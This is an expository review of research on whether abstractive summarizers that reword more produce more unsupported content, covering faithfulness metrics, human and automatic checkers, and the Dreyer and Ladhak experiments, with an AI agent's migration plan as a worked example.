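# The tradeoff between faithfulness and abstractiveness in automatic summarization

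## What do "faithful", "extractive" and "abstractive" mean, and how are they measured?

Automatic summarization means having a computer shorten a text while keeping its main content. An extractive summarizer selects sentences from the source and copies them verbatim, while an abstractive summarizer writes new sentences that convey the same information. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) defines the two in roughly this way. Extractive methods came first, and *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) traces the field from early programs that relied on word frequencies to large language models, for which summarization is one task among many. The two terms mark the ends of a scale, since many summaries copy some phrases and rewrite the rest.

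The more a summary rewords its source, the more chances the program has to introduce something the source does not support. Copying is safer but makes the summary longer and choppier. Unsupported content matters more when nobody checks the source. For example, a person who approves an AI agent's plan after reading only a summary of it may approve something other than what the agent will do.

Take a plan of that kind, 35 words long:

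> The agent will migrate the customer database on Saturday night. If the backup check fails, the migration will stop and the old database will stay in use. Records older than seven years may be deleted.

Here are two candidate summaries:

> Summary A: If the backup check fails, the migration will stop.
>
> Summary B: Old records will be deleted after the migration.

Summary A repeats nine words of the plan in their original order. Seven of Summary B's eight words also come from the plan, but the summary is wrong. It changes "may" to "will", which makes the deletion of old records certain rather than possible, and it adds an order for the deletion and the migration that the plan doesn't give.

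### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if it states and implies only what its source supports, whether or not the source is correct. If the backup check in the plan did not exist, Summary A would be false but still faithful. Conversely, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summarizer can add correct background information that the document lacks, which leaves the summary accurate but inconsistent with its source.

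The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "factuality" to mean consistency with the input, and explicitly not truth. Laban and colleagues prefer "consistency". Many researchers call unsupported content "hallucination", even when it is correct.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) does distinguish faithfulness from truth. One of its test articles, about a London politician who had won his party's nomination for mayor, doesn't give the year of the election. A model's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, presumably because that fact was in the model's training data. By the definition above, the added year is unfaithful even though it is true.

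Maynez and colleagues argued that adding information from outside the article need not be a fault, since a good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game, and they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. But in their own data, more than 90 percent of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong, which weakens the case for allowing such additions, at least for the systems of 2020. The case is even weaker when the source is an agent's plan, because no outside reference can confirm that the agent intends a step missing from its plan, the way an encyclopedia can confirm the year of an election.

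### Contradiction and absence

Unsupported content either contradicts the source or adds something the source doesn't contain, and both count as failures. Dreyer and colleagues' instructions to annotators include an example of each. A summary that puts a fire in Seattle when the article puts it in Portland contradicts the article. A summary that says the fire broke out at 2 a.m. when the article gives no time adds a fact.

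Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, turned this into logic. Write D for the source document, E for knowledge about the world, and s for a sentence of the summary. Then:

- s is supported if D implies s. The support is explicit if every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D, and implicit if a reader has to infer something.
- s is contradicting if D implies that s is false.
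- s is fabricated if D implies neither s nor its negation, and adding E does not establish s either.
- s is "out-dependent" if D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.

In their example of the last class, an article mentions that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would accept the summary, but other readers would find no support for it in the article. Earlier benchmarks left annotators to judge such cases by instinct. Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 summary sentences written by a range of language models. About 74 percent were supported, 12 percent fabricated, 3 percent contradicting and 9 percent out-dependent. Sentences that added unsupported information outnumbered those that contradicted the source by about four to one, not counting the out-dependent sentences.

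Summary B is a fabrication because it presents as definite what the plan leaves open. "May be deleted" allows for either deletion or no deletion, so "will be deleted" does not contradict it. The plan also does not rule out deletion after the migration. A reviewer who looks for contradictions between the two texts will therefore find none.

Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. This distinction concerns where the words came from, not whether they contradict the source. For example, one model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when summarizing an article that mentioned both Khan and the office but did not confirm that he had held it. The error is intrinsic, even though the claim is unsupported rather than contradicted.

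### Human judges

The most direct way to score faithfulness is to show people the source and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful to the source. Researchers have found that the scores depend a surprising amount on how they ask.

In a pilot study for *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found that crowdworkers could not agree on whether incoherent sentences, such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3", were faithful to the source. They therefore built a decision tree in which workers first judged whether a sentence was meaningful and assessed its faithfulness only if it was. Workers who answered "unfaithful" then said whether the information was absent from the source or contradicted it. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators in two pilot rounds and had them mark the exact words that lacked support, with three annotators for each of 2,500 article-summary pairs.

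Dreyer and colleagues narrowed the task by having each worker judge a single summary sentence against the nine most similar sentences from the source. Only about 15 percent of applicants passed the entry test. When the researchers sent out the same 600 summaries twice, several weeks apart, the workers rated 91.2 percent and then 92.0 percent of them as faithful. Across seven other sets of summaries, the rates correlated at 0.88 with those of professional news editors. Averages over hundreds of summaries therefore seem reliable enough to compare systems, but individual judgments may still be wrong. People often disagree about single sentences, and they disagree more when the wording is new. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, an average of 70 to 72 percent of workers agreed with the majority on highly abstractive summaries, compared with 76 to 95 percent on summaries closer to the source.

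Human verdicts on whole summaries may also not follow the usual definition of faithfulness, under which one unsupported sentence makes the entire summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply this rule. Five language models scored every sentence in four standard benchmarks, and the sentence scores were combined by taking either the minimum, which is the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. The mean matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Model errors could explain this result, since wrongly marking one sentence as unsupported can lower the minimum much more than the mean. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore checked the models' judgments on 492 sentences by hand and found error rates low enough for the comparison to hold.

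They also looked for errors in summaries that people had judged faithful. They selected summaries in which all five models marked the same sentence as unfaithful, and an annotator rechecked those sentences against the source. Of the 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that a human reader is an unreliable final check, because people tend to pass a summary with two sound sentences and one invented one. Marking individual words, or judging one sentence at a time, at least keeps the good sentences from influencing the judgment of a bad one.

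### Automatic checkers

Human judgment is slow and costs money, so researchers have built programs to imitate it. One family uses entailment models. Such a model takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis. Laban and colleagues found that it matters a great deal how much text goes in at once. In their example, a model that received a whole document and a whole summary gave a probability of 0.91 that the document implied the summary, although the last of the three summary sentences had no support. They then ran the model on every pair of sentences separately:

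| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of their method keeps the highest number in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04), which is the best support that any source sentence gives. The 0.04 makes the unsupported sentence easy to identify. The method then averages the three numbers to get a final score of 0.67, whereas the strict rule would have given 0.04. Averaging therefore gives partial credit, as Zhang and colleagues found that people do.

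Another family of checkers uses question answering. The one Durmus and colleagues built masks a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and has a model turn the rest into a question. A second model answers the question from the source, and the program compares that answer with the masked phrase. One summary said Dean Marney and Steven Reid might return for a football match. When the question was who could return along with Reid, the answer from the source was "Ross Wallace", and the mismatch exposed the error. The method can only catch errors that its questions cover. Because it masks names and noun phrases, a checker of this kind would probably generate a question about what will be deleted in Summary B, get the answer "records older than seven years", and find a partial match, but no question would test the change from "may" to "will".

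Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about whether question-based or entailment measures work better, even though both used the same collection of BBC articles. Durmus and colleagues found that their question-based scores correlated with human judgments at 0.26, while entailment scores showed no relation to them. Maynez and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 for entailment and 0.04 for question answering. The two studies used different models for both methods, and evidently how a measure is built matters more than which type it is.

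More recently, the best checker has been a general language model with the definitions in its prompt. In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6 percent, a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful sentences equally, so that guessing gives 50. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 66.1 percent. GPT-5 still missed 28 percent of the unfaithful sentences. Rewording a summary without changing its meaning can also shift a checker's score, as Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) found in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*.

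### Coverage, density and compression

Measuring how much a summary copies is far easier than measuring its faithfulness, because a program can count copying exactly. The standard formulas come from *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which introduced them to describe 1.3 million news summaries from 38 publishers.

Their procedure starts by finding the copied fragments. It begins at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also appears somewhere in the source. That run is a fragment, and the search resumes after it. If the word does not occur in the source at all, the procedure counts it as new and moves on by one. With the fragments in hand:

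> coverage = (sum of the fragment lengths) / (number of words in the summary)
>
> density = (sum of the squared fragment lengths) / (number of words in the summary)
>
> compression ratio = (number of words in the source) / (number of words in the summary)

Summary A is a single fragment of nine words, so its coverage is 9/9 = 1 and its density is 81/9 = 9. Summary B breaks into "old", "records", "will", "be deleted" and "the migration", with "after" as the only new word. The fragment lengths are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so coverage is 7/8 and density is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/8 = 11/8. The compression ratios are 35/9 ≈ 3.9 for A and 35/8 ≈ 4.4 for B. News summaries are much more compressed. The articles that Grusky and colleagues collected average 659 words, and the summaries average 27.

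The two summaries have similar coverage but different densities, because the density formula squares the length of each fragment. Density is the length of the fragment that an average word of the summary belongs to, so it is high only when the summary copies long unbroken runs of words. Grusky and colleagues added it because they observed that somebody can rearrange an article's words to convey ideas the article does not contain. The drawback is that density has no fixed maximum. A nine-word quotation scores 9 and a thirty-word quotation scores 30, although both are entirely copied.

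### Novel n-grams and MINT

The most common measure of abstractiveness is the share of a summary's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that do not occur in the source. In Summary B, one of the eight words is new, as are five of the seven word pairs and all six triples. Human writers vary on this measure, as shown by two collections of news summaries used throughout this research. Durmus and colleagues found that 51 percent of word pairs were new in CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries are bullet points from the two outlets' websites, and 85 percent in XSum, where the summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article.

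A high share of new n-grams does not necessarily mean that a summary rewords its source well. See, Liu and Manning warned in *Get To The Point* (2017) that the count also includes a model's garbled words and fabrications. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, object that the measure ignores length. A 20-word summary with half its words new gets the same score whether the source has 100 words or 10,000. Their replacement multiplies the harmonic mean of the two lengths by the cube of the share of new words. This barely corrects for source length, because the harmonic mean rises only from 33 to 40 between the two cases. They also label summaries a "hallucination risk" if they are much more novel than a human-written one, without checking whether the flagged summaries are unfaithful.

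Dreyer and colleagues built the score called MINT to combine several kinds of overlap. It has five ingredients. Four are n-gram precisions, p₁ to p₄: the share of the summary's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that do occur in the source. The fifth is the longest-common-subsequence ratio, or lcsr. This is the largest number of summary words that appear in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the summary. MINT is one minus the harmonic mean of the five:

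> MINT = 1 − 5 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ + 1/lcsr)

The subsequence ratio is there to catch light editing. In one of their examples a model copied a 15-word sentence about a court and swapped two words for synonyms. Only 4 of the 12 four-word runs survive, which looks like heavy rewriting, but 13 of the 15 words are still there in order. (The paper prints 12.)

For Summary A all five ingredients equal 1, and MINT is 0. For Summary B the precisions are 7/8, 2/7, 0 and 0, and the subsequence ratio is 4/8, from "old … records … be deleted". A harmonic mean cannot handle zeros, so Dreyer and colleagues smooth the counts by averaging each with its neighbors. The precisions become roughly 0.71, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.06, and MINT is about 84 percent. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest values, so the lack of long copied runs affects the score more than the many copied words do. Summary B is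 mostly copied according to coverage and highly abstractive according to MINT. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that one system "copies more" than another means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Overlap and meaning

All of these formulas compare strings of letters. None of them involves what the strings mean. Two more summaries of the same plan make the point:

> Summary C: If the backup check fails, the migration will not stop.
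>
> Summary D: Should the backup test fail, the transfer halts.

| Summary | Coverage | Density | New word pairs | MINT | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 9.0 | 0% | 0% | yes |
| B | 0.88 | 1.4 | 71% | 84% | no |
| C | 0.90 | 6.5 | 22% | 20% | no |
| D | 0.38 | 0.6 | 86% | 92% | yes |

Summary C differs from Summary A by one word and reverses its meaning. Summary D shares only three words with the plan, two of them "the", but is faithful to it. No cutoff on any of the four measures separates the faithful summaries from the unfaithful ones. Even a summary made entirely of copied words can mislead. "Records may be deleted" has a coverage of 1 because every word comes from the plan, but it omits the seven-year limit, so a reader could think it applies to any record.

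Word overlap is also a weak guide to faithfulness on real summaries. Durmus and colleagues computed several standard overlap scores between summary sentences and their sources and compared them with human judgments of faithfulness. The correlations were about 0.12 to 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail, where models copy heavily, and there was no significant correlation on XSum, where they reword nearly everything. Because reusing words is different from preserving meaning, the definitions don't imply a link between rewording and unsupported content. Only experiments that measure the two separately can establish one.

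## Do summaries that reword more contain more unsupported content?

In 2020 Durmus and colleagues compared rewording and faithfulness across five summarization programs. The programs were trained on articles paired with human-written summaries, from either CNN/DailyMail or XSum, and two of them had a version for each collection. How much a program reworded depended more on the collection than on the program's design. For example, the pointer-generator, a program from 2017, either copies a word from the source or picks one from its own vocabulary at each step. In its summaries, 3 percent of the word pairs were new after training on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 74 percent after training on XSum. For BERTSUM, which builds on a language model already trained on general text, the figures were 15 and 76 percent.

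The researchers then collected 1,000 sentences for each program and collection. They left out any sentence that was an exact copy of a source sentence or of an unbroken part of one, since such sentences are very likely to be faithful. From the remaining sentences that at least four of five workers found meaningful, the researchers drew 200 and had workers compare these with the source. The score is the average share of workers who answered "faithful":

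| Program | Learned from | New word triples | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | CNN/DailyMail | 13% | 70.1% |
| Bottom-Up | CNN/DailyMail | 42% | 64.2% |
| FastRL | CNN/DailyMail | 50% | 68.3% |
| BERTSUM | CNN/DailyMail | 39% | 95.0% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 97% | 40.3% |
| TConvS2S | XSum | 99% | 39.0% |
| BERTSUM | XSum | 98% | 60.5% |

Every XSum score is lower than every CNN/DailyMail score. BERTSUM scored 95.0 percent on CNN/DailyMail and 60.5 percent on XSum, and the pointer-generator scored 70.1 and 40.3 percent. The programs also wrote more meaningless sentences on XSum, so the drop would be larger if those counted as failures.

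The pattern does not hold within CNN/DailyMail, however. BERTSUM's sentences had three times as many new word triples as the pointer-generator's, yet they were 25 points more faithful. FastRL reworded more than Bottom-Up and was slightly more faithful.

BERTSUM leads the pointer-generator largely because the comparison leaves out copied sentences. About 70 percent of the pointer-generator's CNN/DailyMail output was copied verbatim, compared with 14 percent of BERTSUM's, so the comparison covers less than a third of the pointer-generator's output. If all the copied sentences were faithful, the scores for the full output would be about 91 percent for the pointer-generator and 96 percent for BERTSUM. Dreyer and colleagues later had workers judge sentences from the same two programs without leaving any out. The workers rated 92.5 percent of the pointer-generator's sentences as faithful and 90.0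 percent of BERTSUM's.

The pointer-generator rarely made errors overall because it mostly copied. When it did reword, workers rejected about 30 percent of its sentences, even though only 13 percent of the word triples in them were new. Slight changes were enough to cause errors. For example, an article about the death of the world's oldest person gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898, and Bottom-Up wrote that she had died on that day.

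Dreyer and colleagues found a stronger exception when they compared Bottom-Up with BART, a language model trained on 160 gigabytes of general text before it learned to summarize. On CNN/DailyMail the two reworded almost equally, with MINT scores of 17.2 and 16.8 percent, but workers rated 67.3 percent of Bottom-Up's sentences as faithful and 91.2 percent of BART's. The two programs differed by about 24 points even though they learned to summarize from the same articles, so the quality of the program matters as well.

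### Unsupported content in the reference summaries

CNN/DailyMail and XSum also differ in the reliability of their reference summaries, the human-written texts that a program learns to reproduce. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. If only the opening sentence gives a person's first name, for example, that name appears in the summary but not in the source.

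Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 of these reference summaries along with summaries of the same articles by four programs. The table counts a summary if all three annotators marked the same word as unsupported. The two middle columns overlap because some summaries have both kinds of error.

| Written by | Misuses the article | Adds outside material | Any unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
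| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

About 77 percent of the reference summaries were unfaithful to the articles that came with them. The journalists knew the story and had made no mistakes, but the collection had removed from each article the sentence in which they told it. A program trained on such pairs is rewarded for producing details it cannot find in the article, so it may learn to make them up. The programs added outside material nearly as often as the journalists did, as we would expect if they were imitating them. But nearly all of the programs' additions were wrong, while the journalists' were presumably true.

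The table shows that the programs misused material from the article in 17 to 20 percent of summaries, more than twice the journalists' rate, so imitation can't fully explain their errors. Maynez and colleagues attribute this misuse to a weak grasp of the document as a whole. The pointer-generator added outside material least often, probably because it can copy, but it misused the article most often.

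Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tried to keep a model from imitating such additions. They used a classifier to check the names, dates and numbers in the training summaries, and penalized the model during training for those the classifier labeled false. Its summaries became significantly more factual, although it reworded about as much as before. They also labeled 2,838 such items by hand in 800 summaries that BART wrote for XSum articles. About 30 percent had no support in the article, but roughly half of those were true. BART evidently fills gaps with what it learned earlier and is right more often than the 2020 programs were, although the two studies counted different things.

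If bad references cause unsupported content, removing them should help. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) reviews several attempts and concludes that such filtering tends to improve faithfulness but can make summaries less informative. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), the filter flagged names and similar items that appear in a reference but not in its article. Dropping the affected sentences lowered the rate of unsupported content by 26.8 percent on CNN articles. On XSum, the best method was dropping whole examples, which lowered the rate by only 3.3 percent even though XSum has worse references. This may be because the filter only recognizes unsupported names, so it would miss a reference that adds an unsupported claim about a person the article mentions.

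Recent language models, which did not learn to summarize from XSum alone, make a different mix of errors. In summaries by the high-utility models in *HALoGEN* (2025), 83 percent of the unsupported statements misrepresented the source and 17 percent added an outside fact.

CNN/DailyMail and XSum therefore differ in both the amount of rewording and the quality of the references, so comparing them cannot establish how much each contributes to unsupported content. Two groups of researchers have since run experiments that come closer to separating the two effects.

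### Penalizing copied phrases

Dreyer and colleagues had the same model summarize the same articles several times with different amounts of copying. One article reports that a panda cub at the National Zoo made his debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The summaries with MINT scores of 46 and 67 percent, where a higher score means more rewording, were correct. The summary at 80 percent wrongly stated that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the live-streamed birth lasted five minutes.

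The researchers controlled copying while the model was writing, without retraining it. A summarization model assigns a probability to every possible summary, and the software searches for one with a high probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied that probability by a discount for each fragment that the summary copies from the source:

> discount = 2^(−length² / h²)

Length is the number of copied words in a row, and h, the length at which the discount equals one half, sets how strict the penalty is. With h = 4, a four-word fragment has a discount of 2^(−16/16) = 0.5, and an eight-word fragment has one of 2^(−64/16) = 0.0625. Two separate four-word fragments copy as many words as the eight-word fragment, but their combined discount is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A summary with the one long fragment therefore needs four times as high a probability from the model to outrank a summary with the two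 short ones.

In practice the software applies the discount word by word. When a candidate word would extend a copied fragment, it multiplies the word's probability by the discount for the new length and divides it by the discount for the old length. With h = 4, the first word of a fragment keeps 96 percent of its probability, the fourth keeps 74 percent and the eighth keeps 52 percent, so the penalty is small for a word or two and grows with every word copied. Setting h to 2 makes the penalty much stricter. Dividing by the discount instead of multiplying by it rewards copying.

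The researchers used four versions of BART. One had learned from CNN/DailyMail and one from XSum. The other two had learned from Multi-News, a collection in which professional editors summarized clusters of articles about the same event. With four or five settings per version there were 17 sets of summaries. Workers judged 600 summaries from each set, which makes 10,200 judgments in total. The table gives the percentage that they rated faithful, with the MINT score in parentheses:

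| Learned from | Copying rewarded | No adjustment | Penalty, h = 4 | Penalty, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 94.8 (9.7) | 91.2 (17.6) | 87.0 (43.5) | 76.7 (70.8) |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 82.2 (26.8) | 73.5 (37.0) | 68.5 (56.1) | 53.5 (76.2) |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 73.5 (33.6) | 66.5 (45.9) | 59.7 (62.3) | 46.5 (79.7) |
| XSum | 51.7 (74.5) | 45.3 (80.8) | 43.7 (84.0) | 40.7 (88.3) |

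The XSum version reworded so heavily that the researchers also tried a stronger reward for copying, with h = 1. This lowered its MINT score to 55.8 percent and raised its faithfulness to 53.7 percent.

Faithfulness fell at all 13 steps toward more rewording, across all four versions. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single small step, such as the one from 45.3 to 43.7 percent, which could be due to chance. With 600 judgments per setting, chance can move a result by two or three points. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of unfaithful sentences rose from about 5 percent to 23 percent. These results are the clearest evidence that rewording itself causes errors, because the model, its training and the articles stayed the same.

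The CNN/DailyMail results also suggest that BART's good faithfulness score there depends on copying. The human-written summaries in that collection have an average MINT score of 59.6 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for BART's unadjusted output. By interpolation between the settings, BART would be faithful about 81 percent of the time if it reworded as much as the human-written summaries it was trained on.

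Rewording does not explain all of the difference between the collections, though. To compare the versions at equal abstractiveness, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each version's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at a MINT score of 50 percent. The CNN/DailyMail version was 84.4 percent faithful and the XSum version 56.7 percent. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because that version's lowest MINT score was 55.8 percent, but two measured results support the same conclusion. At similar MINT scores, 70.8 for the CNN/DailyMail version and 74.5 for the XSum version, the first was 76.7 percent faithful and the second 51.7 percent, a gap of 25 points.

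If anything, the judging was lenient toward the XSum version. Dreyer and colleagues restored each XSum article's missing opening sentence before showing workers the article, so details that BART had guessed counted as faithful if they appeared in that sentence. Workers still judged close to half of the XSum version's sentences unfaithful, even with the strongest reward for copying.

The two Multi-News versions show the effect of mismatched references more clearly, because both learned from the same summaries. The researchers cut each cluster of articles to its first 800 words for one version and its first 500 for the other but left the summaries whole, so the 500-word input was missing more of what the editors had written about. At a MINT score of 50 percent, the 800-word version was 68.9 percent faithful and the 500-word version 64.4 percent. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the 500-word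 version learned to invent more. But it also received less input when generating its own summaries, so training may not explain the whole 4.5-point gap.

Dreyer and colleagues proposed comparing systems by a combined score that gives faithfulness twice the weight of the MINT score. The strictest penalty scores best on CNN/DailyMail, with 74.7 compared with 66.7 for no adjustment. The weights reflect a view that rewording is valuable in itself. Almost one sentence in four is unfaithful at that setting, so someone who has to act on a summary would be unlikely to prefer it.

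### Side effects of the penalty

Experiments that use the penalty may not isolate the effect of rewording. The penalty pushes the model away from its most probable wording, and a model may make more mistakes in any wording it would not normally produce.

The rewards for copying help to test this because they also push the model away from its usual wording, but in the opposite direction. If interference alone caused the errors, faithfulness should have fallen there too, but it rose in every version, by 3.6 points on CNN/DailyMail, by 8.7 and 7.0 on Multi-News, and by up to 8.4 on XSum. Iyer and Caragea (2026) got a similar result with newer language models in *BLooP*. Human judges found the models' summaries more faithful when the software favored word pairs from the source.

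Interference therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of copying, but it could still add to the damage when the penalty is strict. The overall quality of the summaries gives some indication of this. Dreyer and colleagues found that the milder penalty (h = 4) hardly changed ROUGE, a standard score for how much a summary overlaps with the human-written one. The score went from 41.0 to 41.5 on CNN/DailyMail and stayed at 36.8 on XSum. Workers who compared CNN/DailyMail summaries with and without this penalty found the penalized ones more informative in 46.5 percent of cases and less informative in 36.5 percent, and slightly preferred them for coherence. The milder penalty evidently did no general harm on CNN/DailyMail, but faithfulness there still dropped from 91.2 to 87.0 percent.

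With h = 2, ROUGE fell to 39.3 on CNN/DailyMail and by about two points on Multi-News, so some of the much larger loss of faithfulness at that setting may come from forcing the model into awkward wording. The 4-point loss under the milder penalty is the more reliable estimate of how much rewording reduces faithfulness, although it covers a smaller change in MINT score, from 17.6 to 43.5.

The way workers judged the summaries could also exaggerate the effect. They saw only nine sentences of the source, chosen by software. The software is more likely to miss the supporting passage when a summary rewords heavily, and workers would then reject a faithful sentence. Because the software compared meanings rather than exact words, this risk is smaller. The workers' close agreement with professional editors is also reassuring, but it applies to whole sets of summaries, and Dreyer and colleagues do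 not report whether it was as close for the most heavily reworded ones.

### Training on references that copy more or less

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) varied the training data but not how the summaries were generated. They avoided XSum because its references are unfaithful and CNN/DailyMail because its references copy too much. Instead they used Gigaword, where the task is to write a news headline from the first sentence of the article, and WikiHow, where the task is to summarize a paragraph of instructions in one short sentence.

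The researchers sorted the training examples by the coverage of their reference summaries, divided them into four groups of roughly equal size, and trained a separate copy of BART on each. A model trained only on references with many new words will use many new words too, without any penalty. For a paragraph about outsourcing work, the models from the lowest- and highest-coverage groups both wrote faithful summaries. The first wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers," and the second wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work," which uses only words from the source.

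Each model summarized the same 200 articles from a collection, and three workers judged every summary:

| Training group | Gigaword: coverage | Gigaword: faithful | WikiHow: coverage | WikiHow: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| 4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

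The paper's main table has the WikiHow columns the other way round from the order given here, which would mean that faithfulness rose from 67.8 to 91.1 percent. That seems to be a printing error, because only the order here fits the WikiHow results for other models and the paper's description of how those models compare with these four. If so, faithfulness on WikiHow rose by about 9 points instead of 23.

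On both Gigaword and WikiHow, the models that copied more were more faithful, but the gains shrank as copying increased. On Gigaword, going from 50 to 74 percent coverage added 15 points of faithfulness, while going from 74 to 87 percent added only 2.5, which could be chance in a sample of 200 summaries. WikiHow levels off in a similar way. If this pattern is general, a summarizer that already takes three quarters of its words from the source gains little by copying more single words. Coverage counts scattered words and long quotations alike, so these results don't show whether copying whole passages would help further.

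Ladhak and colleagues connected the four points for each collection to form a tradeoff curve, which shows how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of copying. The curve serves as a baseline for new methods. Several of these methods had improved faithfulness mostly by copying more.

They also ran three automatic checkers on some of their summaries, and these too gave higher scores to models that copied more. The human judgments make the result convincing. The checkers' scores alone would be weak evidence because, as Durmus and colleagues had pointed out, entailment models may rely on shared words as a shortcut. A model that did this would favor copied text whether or not it was faithful.

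### Other differences between the training groups

The models in this experiment wrote as they were trained to, so nothing forced them into unusual wording. The weakness is that the four groups of references may differ in more than how much they copy from the source.

The most serious possibility is that the low-coverage group also has the least faithful references. Invented or outside details often introduce new words, such as names or numbers, so sorting references by their share of new words tends to group good rewording with unsupported additions. Gigaword is open to this problem by design, because headline writers could draw on the whole article while the model gets only the first sentence. A headline that refers to something in a later paragraph will contain words that the first sentence lacks.

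Ladhak and colleagues cite earlier research that found Gigaword's references much cleaner than XSum's overall, but they do not report how often the references in each group were unfaithful. The 17-point rise on Gigaword may therefore reflect better references as well as more copying, so copying alone could account for less than the full 17 points.

One result weakly suggests that reference quality did play a part. Ladhak and colleagues also trained a model on all of Gigaword, about four times as much data as any one group. It copied slightly more than the model trained on group 3, with 76.1 percent coverage against 73.6, but it was less faithful, with 83.3 percent against 86.7. More copying and more data should both have made it more faithful. A simple explanation is that the model learned to add unsupported content from the references in the lower groups, but the difference in faithfulness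 is small enough to be due to chance.

On WikiHow, the groups also differ in length. The training articles average 51 words in the lowest-coverage group and 92 in the highest, while the summaries shrink from 7.6 words to 5.5, so the compression ratio rises from under 7 to almost 17. A longer article has more words to match, which raises coverage even without more deliberate copying. A shorter summary makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. Gigaword is the better test because its articles average 31 or 32 words and its summaries about 8 in all four groups, so length cannot explain the result there.

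### Rewording versus training data

Rewording leads to more unsupported content in models of this generation. The penalty experiment and the training experiment both point to this, and their results are unlikely to agree by accident because the experiments have different weaknesses. The penalty may force a model into awkward wording, but the models in the training experiment write normally. Sorting the references for the training experiment may change their quality along with their wording, a problem the penalty experiment avoids by keeping the training the same.

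The penalty experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much of the faithfulness gap disappears when the two versions of BART reword equally. Without any adjustment, the CNN/DailyMail version was 91.2 percent faithful and the XSum version 45.3 percent, a difference of 46 points. At a MINT score of 50 percent for both, the difference is 28 points, or about two fifths smaller. The measured results at MINT scores of 70.8 and 74.5, where faithfulness differs by 25 points, give a similar estimate.

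The remaining three fifths comes from the training data, since both versions used the same underlying model. Bad references probably account for much of that, because about 77 percent of XSum's reference summaries are unfaithful to their articles. But the datasets also differ in their articles and summary lengths, and nobody has separated these effects. The Multi-News comparison, which changed only how much of the source the model could read, produced a gap of 4.5 points. That cut was much milder than XSum's, which removed the sentence the model had to write.

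Within a single version of BART, going from the least to the most rewording lowered faithfulness by between 3 and 6 points for every 10-point increase in MINT. The drop was about 3 points on CNN/DailyMail, 4 on XSum and almost 6 on the two Multi-News versions. XSum has very unreliable references but not the steepest decline, so bad references do not seem to determine how quickly faithfulness falls as a model rewords more, though they do seem to affect how faithful the model is to begin with. A developer who cleans up the training data can therefore expect a more faithful summarizer at every level of rewording, but these results show no sign that faithfulness would stop falling as rewording increases.

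## Why do rewording and shortening introduce unsupported statements?

Most summarizers reword and shorten a text at the same time, but either operation can change the meaning on its own. Suppose a plan contains this sentence:

> The agent may delete backups only if the disk is full.

Rewording and shortening can each change a sentence's meaning. Suppose the source sentence is "The agent may delete the backups once the disk is full." Replacing "may" with "will" leaves the length unchanged but turns a permission into a commitment. Shortening the sentence to "The agent may delete backups" keeps the permission but drops the condition that the disk is full.

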